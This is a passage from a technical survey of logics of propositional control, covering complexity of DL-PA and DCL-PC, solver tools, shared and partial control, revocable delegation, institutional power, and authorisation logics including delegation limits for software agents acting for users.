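In the middle row, it is E's turn and nowin is true, but one of her moves makes nowin false. The second condition fails, so the whole formula is false.

The mistake is that "after any series of moves" includes A's blunders. A needs only one good move at each turn, but the formula also tests positions that a sensible A would never allow. Nor does nowin register the blunder, since it changes only when the target becomes true. (The variable r has no part in this, and the same thing happens without it.)

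A machine helped to find the error. One of the four realised that if the translation worked, a similar one should work on a problem known to be in PSPACE, using NuSMV, a program that checks temporal properties of finite systems. They wrote this instance of Peek as a NuSMV file, and the result contradicted the translation.

### Checking a long iteration by halves

The 2014 paper also gives a correct proof that both problems are in PSPACE for DL-PA and, through the translation, for DCL-PC. The star is the difficult case because a short program may need an enormous number of rounds, too many to store in polynomial memory.

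Here is such a program, adapted from a counter that Balbiani and colleagues wrote in DL-PA:

1 ⇝_q 2 ∪ (1 ⇝_p 2 ; 2 ⇝_q 1)

The pair (1, 2) denotes the allocation in which agent 1 controls p and agent 2 controls q. Only one option can run in each round, and the program goes through the allocations in the order (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), after which it can no longer run. With k variables, a program that follows the same pattern runs for 2^k − 1 rounds but can be written with only k(k + 1)/2 basic transfers. For 20 variables, that is 1,048,575 rounds and 210 transfers.

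The algorithm checks whether repeating the program can lead from (1, 1) to (2, 2) by trying each possible number of rounds in turn. If the number is even, it looks for a *midpoint* that the program can reach in half the rounds and from which it can reach the end in the other half. If the number is odd, the algorithm takes a single round first.

| Rounds | What the algorithm checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
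| 0 | whether (1, 1) and (2, 2) are the same | no |
| 1 | whether one round leads from (1, 1) to (2, 2) | no |
| 2 | whether some midpoint is one round from each end; only (1, 2) follows (1, 1), and it does not lead to (2, 2) | no |
| 3 | one round to (1, 2), then a midpoint for the other two; (2, 1) works | yes |

(The published algorithm works on DL-PA valuations. The table leaves out those that do not describe an allocation, all of which fail as midpoints.)

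The algorithm saves memory by reusing it. When a midpoint fails, the algorithm overwrites it with the next candidate, and after checking the first half of the run, it uses the same memory for the second. With k variables in DL-PA, a star adds at most 2k − 1 levels of nested calls, and each level stores only a few valuations. For k = 20, a run of up to a million rounds needs at most 39 levels.

The algorithm tries every midpoint instead of guessing one. It also avoids the 2010 error over negation, because each function takes an extra input bit that specifies whether to confirm that something holds or that it fails, with a separate procedure for each.

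The proof establishes the complexity, but the algorithm is a poor choice in practice. It repeatedly recomputes the same short stretches, so it can take far longer than a search that stores the allocations it has reached. The small case has only 81 allocations, and even a million would fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory.

### Cheaper and more expensive questions

Checking takes less computation in a logic without choices. Each basic step of DLPC has exactly one outcome, so a computer can do model checking by carrying out the steps. Herzig and Troquard prove that satisfiability is NP-complete, since pushing the steps inward gives an ordinary propositional formula at most three times as long. A standard SAT solver, a program that searches for a satisfying valuation, can then be run on that formula.

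Adding steps that quantify over agents or values, such as "some agent in J gains p" or "the agents in J may reset p", raises the complexity of checking to PSPACE. In one example, a conference chair hands out papers to reviewers, and the question is whether some distribution gives each paper three reviewers and no reviewer more than four papers, while still allowing the reviewers to keep acceptances below a limit. Checking one fixed distribution and one fixed set of verdicts would need no quantification.

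Because of this difference, no efficient procedure can always remove ability operators unless NP equals PSPACE. Such a procedure would reduce a PSPACE-complete problem to one in NP.

Between these extremes, computational complexity depends on how deeply the operators are nested. In *A Computational Perspective on Fragments of the Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments*, a talk on joint work with Herzig, Saffidine (2021) shows that without the star, satisfiability starts at NP and rises one level of the *polynomial hierarchy* with each layer of nested operators. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes between NP and PSPACE, in which each level allows one more switch between "some" and "all". Expressing whether a coalition can guarantee an objective goal takes just one "some" and one "all", so this common question is on the second level.

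*Resource Separation in Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments* adds programs that run in parallel, but model checking and satisfiability stay in PSPACE because the extended language can be translated back into DL-PA. *First-Order Coalition Logic* (2025) extends Coalition Logic with quantification over objects. It proves that model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete but satisfiability is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

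### Tools and the sizes they handle

One program that works on DL-PA directly is *dl-pa*, written in C++. It can check a formula against a valuation, list every valuation that makes a formula true, or generate random formulas, and it supports the star. Its names for variables may contain brackets and commas, which suits the translation from DCL-PC. In its input language, the handover of r in the small case is:

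```
{p, s, c(1,p), c(1,q), c(2,r), c(3,s)}
< ?c(2,r)? \seq (c(2,r) <- \neg \top) \seq (c(3,r) <- \top) >
< ?\top? \cup (?c(3,r)? \seq (r <- \top))
         \cup (?c(3,r)? \seq (r <- \neg \top)) > r
```

The documentation gives no timings or instance sizes, and the test suite covers only model checking. The tool is reasonable for examples of this size, but anyone with a larger system would have to measure its performance first.

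De Lima and Herzig (2014), in *Tableaux for Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments*, show that a model checker can also decide satisfiability. One prefixes the formula with a program that sets each of the formula's variables to true or false, then checks the result in any model. The new formula is at most three times as long as the original. They also describe a procedure that breaks a formula into simpler ones and closes each branch that contains a contradiction. This procedure needs polynomial memory for formulas without the star, the operator for repeating a program, and exponential time for formulas with it.

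A third route is to translate DL-PA into quantified Boolean formulas and run one of the many solvers for them. Saffidine gives a translation whose length is only quadratic, again using midpoints. It writes out one half of an iteration and adds a variable X under "for all". The half runs from the start to the midpoint when X is true, and from the midpoint to the end when X is false. Writing out both halves would double the formula's length at every halving.

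Each halving therefore adds two *alternations* (switches between ∃ and ∀). In the small case, no transfer program needs more than 80 rounds, so seven halvings are enough, and the star adds about 14 alternations.

This translation also gives an efficient way to remove the star. Translating a DL-PA formula into a quantified Boolean formula, then turning each quantifier back into a choice between +p and −p, produces an equivalent formula of polynomial length with no star. Balbiani and colleagues relied on the refuted hardness claim when they concluded in 2013 that no efficient method existed unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

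Most solvers require formulas with all quantifiers at the front and no biconditionals (↔), but the translation uses biconditionals to describe assignments, sometimes with quantifiers inside them. *Polynomial Prenexing of QBFs with Non-Monotone Boolean Operators* (Saffidine and Herzig, 2025) gives the first polynomial method for converting such formulas to the required form.

*The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) reports on the latest comparison of solvers. None of the new formulas comes from propositional control, but two families concern games. One is about Connect Four. In the other, GDL-Games, the question is whether a player can score 100 points within a set number of steps whatever the others do, which is close to a question about α-ability.

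| Family | Average variables | Alternations | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic answer sets | about 1,600 | 1 | 0 of 66 |
| Connect Four | about 2,000 | 6 to 24 | 27 of 170 |
| GDL-Games | 13,000 to 19,000 | 10 to 72 | 37 of 152 |
| Feature models | about 428,000 | 1 | 9 of 20 |

The averages and alternations are for the formulas the organisers selected for the main evaluation, and the last column covers everything submitted. Solvers had five minutes per formula in the preliminary runs and fifteen in the main ones.

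Fourteen alternations are well within the range that solvers sometimes handle, so the translation is worth trying on systems too large to enumerate. But a formula with few alternations and few variables can still be hard. Peyrer and Pulina describe another family of formulas, about building a system automatically from a specification, in which solvers left 23 of 334 unsolved. The selected formulas have a single alternation and average only about 193 variables, but they are long, averaging about 244,000 logic gates. The question "can this coalition guarantee the goal after this transfer?" also needs only one alternation if the goal is objective and the transfer is fixed in advance, but a solver may still fail if the goal is very long.

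## Modelling control that is shared, partial or held by no one

DCL-PC assumes that every variable has exactly one controller, who can give it either value at any time. If a real system violates this assumption, a solver will still return answers, but about a different system. The assumption is therefore worth testing before checking anything else.

Grossi and colleagues write the assumptions of CL-PC as formulas, which amount to three questions:

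- Can two agents each ensure, by their own choice alone, that p is true?
- Is there one agent whose choice always settles the value of p?
- Can the variables take every combination of values?

Exclusive control fits if no two agents can each set the same variable on their own, every variable has an agent who can set it alone, and the variables can take any combination of values. An emergency shutdown that any of several monitors can trigger fails the first condition. A committee vote fails the second because no member decides the result alone, and the weather fails it because no agent controls it. A key with three possible holders fails the third if the model has one variable per holder, because no two of those variables can be true together.

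| What happens in the system | What to use instead |
|---|---|
| several agents can each set a fact either way | a set of controllers for each variable |
| an agent can make a fact true but not false | separate control over "true" and "false" |
| agents choose at the same moment and their choices jointly settle a fact | a rule that combines the choices |
| nobody can set a fact | a variable with no controller |
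| a fact has one of several values | a variable with more than two values |

### A set of controllers for each variable

In DLPC, an allocation maps each variable to a *set* of agents, which may be empty or have several members. With three agents there are eight such sets, so the small case has 8⁴ = 4,096 possible allocations instead of 81. The step "i gains p" adds agent i to the set for p, and "i loses p" takes i out of that set, or changes nothing if i is not in it.

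These two steps are enough to describe several kinds of handover:

| Event | Steps |
|---|---|
| i transfers p to j | check that i controls p; i loses p; j gains p |
| i shares p with j | check that i controls p; j gains p |
| j's control of p ends | j loses p |
| i, the only controller, abandons p | i loses p |

Suppose agent 1 in the small case shares p with agent 2 instead of transferring it. The variable p is true, and the goal is to make it false.

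| Ability to achieve ¬p | Contingent | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1, before | yes | yes | yes |
| agent 2, before | no | no | no |
| agent 1, after a transfer | no | no | no |
| agent 2, after a transfer | yes | yes | yes |
| agent 1, after sharing | yes | yes | no |
| agent 2, after sharing | yes | yes | no |

After agent 1 shares control of p with agent 2, both agents control p, but agent 1 can no longer guarantee ¬p. The formula for this α-ability, ◇_1 □_others ¬p, requires ¬p to hold however the others reset their variables after agent 1 has chosen, and agent 2 can now set p back to true.

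The same pattern holds for every objective goal if agent 1 was the only controller of p before it was shared. A coalition containing agent 1 but not agent 2 keeps its contingent and β-abilities but may lose α-abilities. A coalition containing agent 2 but not agent 1 may gain contingent and β-abilities but no α-abilities. All other coalitions are unaffected. A coalition can guarantee a goal only through variables that no outsider can overwrite. Once p is shared, a coalition with agent 1 but not agent 2 can no longer use p in this way, and a coalition with agent 2 but not agent 1 still cannot.

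When a treasurer authorises a secretary to sign cheques, modelling this as shared control represents the secretary's new power and the treasurer's continuing power, but it also removes the treasurer's guarantees. She keeps the possibility of ending the arrangement. In the small case, agent 1 cannot guarantee p ∨ r while it shares p with agent 2, but it could if agent 2 lost p, so ⟨2 loses p⟩ ◇_1 □_others (p ∨ r) is true. A modeller who checks only ◇_1 □_others (p ∨ r) will underestimate agent 1's power.

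### Which laws fail

Among the axioms of DCL-PC, only the allocation axiom fails in these models, so every law proved without it carries over.

The law that an agent regains its old position when a variable goes to another agent and comes back assumes that each variable has exactly one controller. Suppose instead that agents 1 and 2 share p. Agent 1 transfers p to agent 2, which leaves agent 2 as the only controller. Agent 2 then transfers p back, which leaves agent 1 as the only controller, so agent 2 has lost the control over p that it had at the start.

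Variables without a controller cause a different failure, because α- and β-abilities can then depend on the current valuation. If agent 3 abandons s while s is true, no agent can overwrite s. Even the empty coalition can "guarantee" s, and all the agents together cannot make it false. If s is false when agent 3 abandons it, the same holds for ¬s. A modeller must recalculate α-abilities whenever an uncontrolled variable changes.

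A variable that no agent controls can still change in DLPC, because the step "set s to false" needs no agent. Herzig and Troquard treat this step as an event. If agent i is supposed to perform it, they add the condition that i controls s. Without that condition, the step can model changes that no agent makes, such as changes in the weather.

### Sharing the papers at a conference

Herzig and Troquard illustrate shared control with a conference that accepts a paper if at least two of the three opinions on it are positive. Suppose there are four papers and three reviewers. Each opinion is a variable that is true if the opinion is positive, so there are twelve variables. At first, only the chair controls them.

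The chair gives each reviewer one opinion on each paper and keeps control as well. This takes twelve "gain" steps and no "loss" steps, after which each variable has two controllers, the chair and one reviewer. Can the reviewers accept exactly one paper if none of them may give only positive or only negative opinions? They can, for example like this:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
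| Reviewer 1 | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Reviewer 2 | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Reviewer 3 | negative | positive | negative | negative |
| Result | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |

(Herzig and Troquard ask instead for an acceptance rate of at most 25%, but their formula requires every set containing at least a quarter of the papers to include a rejected one. That means fewer than 25%, which for four papers means none. The reviewers can manage this too, if each of them supports a different paper.)

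The reviewers' ability is only contingent, because the chair still controls all twelve variables and could overwrite every opinion. The reviewers therefore cannot guarantee any result that the chair is able to prevent. If the chair then loses control of all twelve variables, in twelve extra steps, control has been transferred rather than shared, and the reviewers can guarantee that exactly one paper is accepted.

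Herzig and Troquard also sketch a version in which control passes to the reviewers, who set the opinions, and then returns to the chair, who may set them again. If the goal concerns only which papers are accepted, the formula for this version is true whenever some set of opinions meets the goal, whatever the reviewers wrote, because the chair controls everything at the end. To find out what the reviewers can achieve, one has to evaluate the goal before control returns to the chair.

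### When controllers choose at the same moment

DLPC runs one step at a time, so if two controllers give a variable different values, the later value stands. It has no rule for the case where the reviewer enters "positive" and the chair enters "negative" at the same moment, which cannot happen under exclusive control.

In *Logics of propositional control*, Gerbrandy (2006) had already generalised CL-PC to cover shared control and *partial* control, where an agent has only some influence over a variable's value. He axiomatised several of the resulting logics and connected them to cylindric modal logic. In his games, an *outcome function* takes the values the agents choose and returns each variable's next value.

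Gerbrandy calls control *full* if an agent can give the variables it controls any combination of values.

A system can be exclusive without being full. In an example by Belardinelli and Herzig, an agent controls two variables, a and b, which are both false, and at each step it must set exactly one to true. Every other agent can then guarantee "a or b" but cannot guarantee a and cannot guarantee b. This breaks the CL-PC law that whoever can guarantee "a or b" can guarantee a or can guarantee b. The law fails even though no variable is shared, because the first agent's actions are restricted.

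Gerbrandy also distinguishes *positive* control, the power to make a variable true, from *negative* control, the power to make it false. Herzig and Troquard suggest adding this distinction to DLPC by giving each variable a set of positive controllers and a set of negative controllers. For a fire alarm that anyone can set off but only the caretaker can reset, the positive set would contain everyone and the negative set only the caretaker. Agents could then gain or lose each kind of control separately.

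Belardinelli, Grandi and colleagues (2017), in *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games*, report Gerbrandy's proof that satisfiability in the general account is decidable for at most two agents and undecidable for three or more. In DLPC, where the effect of every step is fixed, satisfiability is decidable for any number of agents. The undecidable problem is whether any game makes a formula true. A computer can still check a formula in a given finite game with a known outcome function.

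### From potlucks to joint decisions

A *Boolean game* adds goals to propositional control. Each agent exclusively controls some of the variables and has an objective formula as its goal. All agents choose values for their variables at the same time, and each prefers outcomes that satisfy its goal. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) uses a version in which each valuation also has a cost for each agent.

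Novaro, Belardinelli and colleagues (2018), in *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games*, a talk on the 2017 paper, give the example of three friends who organise a potluck. The first chooses the meat, the second the wine and the third the fish. With one variable for each choice, their goals are:

- friend 1: steak → red wine
- friend 2: steak ∨ herring
- friend 3: ¬herring ∧ ¬red wine

The friends cannot all be satisfied, because friends 2 and 3 together require steak without red wine, which friend 1 rules out. Suppose they end up with steak, red wine and no herring. Friend 3 is unhappy, but she controls only the fish and cannot achieve her goal alone. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent would do better by changing only its own choice. In a game without costs, a valuation is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the contingent ability formula ◇_i goal_i → goal_i is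 true for every agent i, so that each agent who could achieve its goal by changing its own variables has already achieved it.

In the talk's second scenario, the friends decide together whether to visit a bridge, a clock and a castle, so no single friend controls whether they visit the castle. One can model such a decision as an *aggregation game*, in which a voting rule combines the agents' choices. In *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting*, Grandi, Grossi and Turrini (2014) show that an ordinary Boolean game is the special case in which each agent is a dictator over its own variables.

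Belardinelli and colleagues build this into concurrent game structures. Several agents may control the same variable, some variables may have no controller, and a transition function computes the next valuation from the current one and everyone's choices. One simple family of rules makes a variable true if the number of agents who set it to true exceeds a threshold. For three friends, the threshold determines how many of them it takes to guarantee each result:

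| Threshold | Needed to guarantee "true" | Needed to guarantee "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one vote is enough) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 (majority) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (unanimity) | 3 | 1 |

All three friends control the variable in each row, so a list of controllers does not determine what anyone can guarantee. The modeller must also specify the rule.

The transition function can also change variables that no agent controls. Belardinelli and colleagues use this for *influence games*, which model how opinions spread through a social network. Each agent controls only whether its opinions are visible. No agent controls the opinions themselves, which change in response to the visible opinions of each agent's influencers. An agent may therefore be able to steer an opinion that it cannot set directly.

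### Reducing shared control to exclusive control

Despite this variety, Belardinelli and colleagues show that one can translate checking with shared control into checking with exclusive control. The construction resembles a ballot:

1. For each agent i and each variable p that i controls, add a private variable vote(i, p), which only i controls.
2. Add a dummy agent, who controls all the original variables and a new variable called turn.
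3. Split each round into two. While turn is false, the agents set their votes and the dummy sets turn to true. While turn is true, the dummy sets the original variables to the values that the transition function gives for those votes, and sets turn back to false. The agents have to clear their votes.

Suppose the friends decide by majority, and friends 1 and 2 want to see the castle.

| Moment | turn | Votes for the castle | Castle on the plan |
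|---|---|---|---|
| start | false | none | no |
| after the friends vote | true | friends 1 and 2 | no |
| after the dummy counts | false | none | yes |

Clearing the votes prevents the agents from using them as memory. A strategy here may depend only on the current state, and leftover votes would let agents react to earlier rounds in a way the original game does not allow.

The formula has to change too. Each round now takes two steps, so "at the next step" becomes "two steps from now". The published translation leaves "until", and therefore "always", unchanged. This is correct if they apply to facts, but it can fail if they apply to another ability. Suppose one vote is enough to put the castle on the plan. In the original game, friend 1 will always be able to put it there in the next round. In the translated game, this is false just after all three have voted against the castle, since friend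 1 can no longer affect the count. The translation can be repaired by evaluating the formulas inside "until" only when turn is false, which adds a few symbols for each "until".

The new structure is moderately larger than the old one. The example with three friends and three places needs 13 variables (nine votes, three places and turn) instead of 3, four agents instead of three, and twice as many steps. In general, the new structure and formula are polynomial in the size of the old ones. Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that model checking for ATL is complete for Δ₃ᵖ, a class in the polynomial hierarchy, as it is with exclusive control. For ATL*, a more expressive version of ATL, it is PSPACE-complete.

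These bounds are stated in terms of the size of the whole game structure, which for influence and aggregation games is exponential in the number of agents and issues. Belardinelli and colleagues leave a compact way of writing the transition function to future work.

The reduction has two further limits that matter when choosing a tool. First, the result is not a DCL-PC model, because the dummy does not fully control its variables. It owns them exclusively but may set them only as the transition function dictates, and a DCL-PC checker would wrongly let it choose freely. Second, the dummy has to see every vote, and Belardinelli and colleagues leave open whether the reduction still works when agents can observe only some of the variables.

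### Many values and no owners

The key with three possible holders needs a different remedy. One true-or-false variable per holder gives eight combinations, but only the three with exactly one holder make sense. If a different agent controls each variable, the agents can produce the other five, such as a key with two holders or none.

*Value Coalition Logic* (Wang, 2026) describes states with variables that each take exactly one value from a finite list. If x is the holder of the key, x = 2 means that agent 2 has it, and [C](x ∈ {1, 2}) means that coalition C can guarantee that agent 1 or agent 2 will have it after one round. Wang proves that the logic is equivalent to Coalition Logic with added constraints that give each variable exactly one value. It therefore adds no expressive power, but the modeller no longer has to write the constraints.

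Unlike the logics of propositional control, it does not assign control of the variables to any agent. Power over a value comes only from the available actions and their outcomes. For example, agent 1 might be able to keep a key or release it, while agent 2 can name itself or agent 3 as the next holder. Agent 2's choice takes effect only if agent 1 releases the key.

| Action | Possible holders afterwards |
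|---|---|
| agent 1 keeps the key | 1 |
| agent 1 releases it | 2 or 3 |
| agent 2 names agent 2 | 1 or 2 |
| agent 2 names agent 3 | 1 or 3 |

Wang shows that a coalition can guarantee that the value will lie in a given set exactly when one of its actions can produce only values in that set. Agent 2 can therefore keep the key from agent 3, or from itself, but cannot determine who gets it, which is a form of partial control that a list of owners could not express.

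The drawback is that handing over the key changes the value of a variable but does not necessarily change what anyone can do. In DLPC, an agent who gains p can set p from then on. In Value Coalition Logic, x = 2 means that agent 2 has the key, but agent 2 can open the door with it only if the modeller has made the outcomes depend on x.

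## Limiting who may pass control on, and taking it back

Someone who lends a key usually expects to get it back, and may not want the borrower to lend it to anyone else. In DCL-PC a lender can count on neither, because, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, this formula is valid:

controls(i, p) ↔ ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩⊤

An agent can give away a variable if and only if it can set that variable's value. Once agent 1 has given p to agent 2, agent 2 can pass it to agent 3, and agent 1 recovers p only if whoever then controls it chooses to give it back. But people often empower someone to make a choice on their behalf without wanting that person to transfer the power to somebody else.

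### A separate right to transfer

The 2010 paper sketches a repair that adds a second allocation, ρ, to each model. ρ records the one agent who may transfer each variable, while the first allocation still records who can set it. Transfers change the first allocation but never ρ. The program i ⇝_p j can now run exactly when i has the transfer right for p, and it moves p to j from whichever agent currently controls p.

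Suppose agent 1 in the small case controls p and has the transfer right for it. The following programs are attempted one after another.

| Program | Can it run? | Who can set p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ⇝_p 2 | yes | agent 2 |
| 2 ⇝_p 3 | no, because agent 2 has no transfer right | agent 2 |
| 1 ⇝_p 3 | yes | agent 3 |
| 1 ⇝_p 1 | yes | agent 1 |

Agent 1 can lend p, prevent agent 2 from lending it on, move the loan to agent 3 and end the loan. In the original DCL-PC, the program that ends the loan did nothing. Here it takes p back without the borrower's consent, and p keeps its current value, as in any transfer.

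With this change, the agent who loses abilities in a transfer is the current controller, who may not be the agent running the program. Four of the six transfer axioms no longer hold, including the law that an agent keeps a variable until it gives the variable away itself. Most of them become valid again if one replaces "i controls p" with ⟨i ⇝_p i⟩⊤, which now means "i has the transfer right for p".

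A borrower can also guarantee less than it appears if the lender can take control back. While agent 2 has p, the formula ◇_2 □_others p is true, because the box covers only what the others can do by setting variables. But ⟨1 ⇝_p 1⟩ ◇_1 ¬p is also true, since agent 1 can take p back and make it false. Anyone assessing what a borrower can guarantee should therefore repeat the check after each transfer the lender could make.

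(The printed definition contains a slip. It describes the move for cases where the current controller differs from the agent running the program, when it should say "differs from the receiver". As printed, it puts no condition on the new allocation when agent 1 controls p itself and gives it to agent 2.)

One can still check such models by translating them into DL-PA. If t(i, p) stands for "i has the transfer right for p", then i ⇝_p j becomes a test of t(i, p), followed by steps that remove control of p from every agent and then give it to j. The translation is short, so checking stays in PSPACE.

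### Higher levels of control

Van der Hoek and colleagues suggest extending the idea to a finite hierarchy. Level 1 is the power to set a variable, and each higher level is the power to transfer the level below. A program i ⇝ᵘ_p j moves level-u control of p to agent j, which requires i to have level u + 1. They call the semantics straightforward but do not spell it out. (They also mention related work by Boella and van der Torre, who in 2008 studied institutions with a hierarchy of authorities.)

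Suppose that agent 2 has level 1 for p, agent 1 has level 2 and agent 3 has level 3. Agent 1 can take p away from agent 2. Agent 3 cannot do so directly, but it can run 3 ⇝²_p 2, which moves agent 1's transfer right to agent 2. Agent 2 can then lend p to anyone, and agent 1 cannot prevent it.

Agent 3 can also collect everything for itself:

⟨3 ⇝²_p 3 ; 3 ⇝¹_p 3⟩ ◇_3 □_others p

This formula is true no matter how the two lower levels are currently distributed. With m levels, the agent at the top needs m − 1 transfers before it can set the variable, and nobody below can block them, because the top level is never transferred. Adding levels therefore increases the number of steps but does not divide the top agent's authority. A system with real checks on its highest officer needs a different model, such as one in which several agents must approve a transfer.

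### Ability and permission as separate facts

A fixed top level is unnecessary if rights are themselves variables. In their 2011 logic of normative systems, Herzig and colleagues write A_i(+p) for "agent i can make p true" and A_i(−p) for "agent i can make p false". Because A_2(+p) is itself a variable, A_1(+A_2(+p)) is one too, and it means that agent 1 can give agent 2 the ability to make p true. Similarly, A_1(−A_2(+p)) means that agent 1 can take that ability away. These variables can be nested to any depth.

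This is more flexible than the second allocation because the right to grant and the right to withdraw are separate, so one official may appoint and another dismiss. A grant is irrevocable if nobody can withdraw it or acquire the ability to withdraw it. To let agent 2 control p but not pass that control to agent 3, the modeller leaves A_2(+A_3(+p)) and A_2(+A_3(−p)) false.

A parallel set of variables records permission. P_i(+p) means that agent i is allowed to make p true, and P_1(+P_2(+p)) means that agent 1 is allowed to permit agent 2 to do so. Permission and ability are independent, so an agent can have either one without the other.

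Herzig and colleagues illustrate the difference with two farmers and three water basins. Farmer 1's field is connected to basins 1 and 2, and farmer 2's field to basin 3, which supplies a town with drinking water. The aim is to give each farmer exclusive access to basin 1 or basin 2 and to disconnect both from basin 3. A policeman can open and close the sluice gates but has no permission to do so. The chief of the water authority can give him permission.

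| Step | Agent | Able at the start | Permitted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| authorise the policeman to change connections | chief | yes | yes |
| disconnect farmer 1 from basin 1 | policeman | yes | no |
| connect farmer 2 to basin 1 | policeman | yes | no |
| disconnect farmer 2 from basin 3 | policeman | yes | no |

The policeman could reach the goal alone, but only by acting without permission, and the chief cannot reach it alone. Together they can reach it with every step permitted.

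Anyone who implements the example needs to correct two details. The printed formula for the initial situation gives the chief the ability to connect fields, but the accompanying text gives it to the policeman, who needs it for the plan. The printed definition of what a coalition can legally achieve checks all permissions in the starting situation. The policeman receives permission only after the first step, so under that definition even the chief and the policeman together would fail. The result holds if each permission is checked when the step takes place.

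### Acts that count as transfers

Unlike opening a sluice gate, the chief's authorisation works because the institution treats something the chief does, such as signing an order, as an authorisation. *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (Jones and Sergot, 1996) formalises this with a connective for "counts as". Within an institution, when an agent brings about one thing, this can count as the agent bringing about another. An agent has *institutional power* when its acts have such effects.

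In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard tie this power to roles. They divide variables into physical facts, which agents can set directly, and institutional facts, which change only when a physical act counts as changing them. Whether an act counts this way depends on the role of the agent who performs it. Having a role is itself an institutional fact, so an act can also change who has which role.

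Suppose agent 1 is the club treasurer who signs her account over to a successor, and that signing a form as treasurer counts as both making agent 2 treasurer and removing agent 1 from office. When agent 1 signs, the office passes to agent 2 in a single step, as a variable does in a DCL-PC transfer. If agent 3 signs the same form, the treasurer stays the same. Agent 1 can still sign forms after leaving office, but her signature no longer changes who is treasurer.

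The order of such acts matters. Suppose that signing a cheque as treasurer counts as paying the rent, and agent 1 wants to pay the rent and hand over the office. She has to sign the cheque first, while she is still treasurer. Herzig and colleagues propose finding out what an agent can achieve with a set of actions by trying each action at most once, in any order where the agent gains an ability before using it and loses it only afterwards. This shortcut fails here because both orders satisfy its condition but only one reaches the goal.

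In *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2006) add the institution's own aims to the conditions for delegating power to an agent. They require both a rule that the agent's act creates an institutional fact and a goal of the institution that the fact be recognised. They distinguish this from giving an agent a goal without any power to achieve it. A similar gap can appear when one person controls a resource and another authorises its use. In *Permission vs authorization*, Boella argues that the resource's owner must both delegate the power to authorise and give a permission that depends on the authorisation. Otherwise, the authorisation has no effect on the resource.

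Withdrawing an agent's institutional power can leave its physical ability intact, and vice versa. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) show this in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* with an owner who consigns goods to a broker. Once the owner instructs him to sell, the broker has a duty to do so, and he can sell as long as his mandate is active and the goods are there. If he becomes insolvent, he loses the power to sell, and a creditor may seize the goods.

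| What has happened | Broker is able to sell | Broker has power to sell | Broker has a duty to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruction | yes | yes | yes |
| instruction, then sale | no | yes | no |
| instruction, then insolvency | yes | no | yes |
| instruction, insolvency, then seizure | no | no | yes |
| instruction, then owner ends the mandate | no | no | yes |

Only the first row is in order. In the second, the broker keeps a power that he can no longer use. In the third, he can still sell goods that he has no power to sell. In the last two, he has a duty that he cannot fulfil. The final row follows from the published rules, under which ending the mandate removes the power but not the duty. Marino and colleagues call a situation *aligned* if every action an agent can take now is backed by a power, and every power or duty can still be exercised or fulfilled by its holder at some point.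 Their model does not determine whether a sale without power transfers ownership, but a designer can use it to search all reachable situations for such mismatches before the system is in use.

### Copying authority

When the treasurer keeps the account and authorises the secretary to sign as well, she copies authority instead of moving it. Authorisation logics deal with this kind of delegation. They were built for computer systems in which a guard, such as the program that protects a file, must decide whether to grant a request. The guard is set up to trust certain people directly, and it has to determine whether a request from anyone else carries the authority of one of them.

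*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) formalizes this reasoning. A *principal* is anything that can make a statement, such as a person, a machine or a cryptographic key. "A *speaks for* B" means that whenever A says something, the guard may treat B as having said it. Under the *hand-off* rule, B can create this relation by saying that A speaks for B.

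Suppose the bank acts on the treasurer's instructions, and a request to pay the rent arrives from an assistant.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the treasurer says that the secretary speaks for her | signed message |
| 2 | the secretary speaks for the treasurer | line 1, hand-off |
| 3 | the secretary says that the assistant speaks for him | signed message |
| 4 | the assistant speaks for the secretary | line 3, hand-off |
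| 5 | the assistant says "pay the rent" | the request |
| 6 | the secretary says "pay the rent" | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | the treasurer says "pay the rent" | lines 2 and 6 |

The bank pays. The treasurer and the secretary can still give instructions of their own, so nobody has lost authority. But the treasurer never agreed to the assistant, and the bank must treat whatever the assistant says as if she had said it. If he says that his cousin speaks for her, then by hand-off the cousin does. Unrestricted "speaks for" has the same defect as DCL-PC, because anyone who can use the authority can pass it on.

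Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum (2003) addressed this in *Delegation Logic*, a language for writing authorisation policies. Each delegation covers a particular kind of statement, such as payment instructions, and has a maximum *depth*. At depth 1 the bank accepts the secretary's statements but not those of anyone he delegates to, so the derivation above stops before line 7. At depth 2 the secretary may delegate one step further, so the assistant's request succeeds. A policy can also require k out of n principals to agree, for instance any two of the treasurer, the secretary and the chair.

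Systems count delegation depth differently, which can cause errors when they exchange policies. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) counts only the onward steps, so 0 forbids further delegation and 1 allows one more step. A limit of 1 copied from Delegation Logic into this scheme would wrongly allow the assistant's request.

### Narrowing grants for software agents

Ibrahim and Li write about AI agents that act for users and recruit other agents while they work. They distinguish six kinds of delegation:

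- *full*: the agent speaks for the user without restriction
- *scoped*: it may take only some of the user's actions or use only some of the user's resources
- *conditional*: it may act only in certain circumstances, such as inside a company network
- *depth-bounded*: only a fixed number of onward delegations may follow
- *temporal*: the authority expires or starts at a set time
- *group*: several principals have to approve the delegation

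In this scheme, an agent may open a folder if a chain of delegations connects the agent to a user who may open it, and if the agent has a session running in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs. Ending either the delegation or the session ends the agent's access. These rules are added to an organisation's existing permissions and do not change human users' access.

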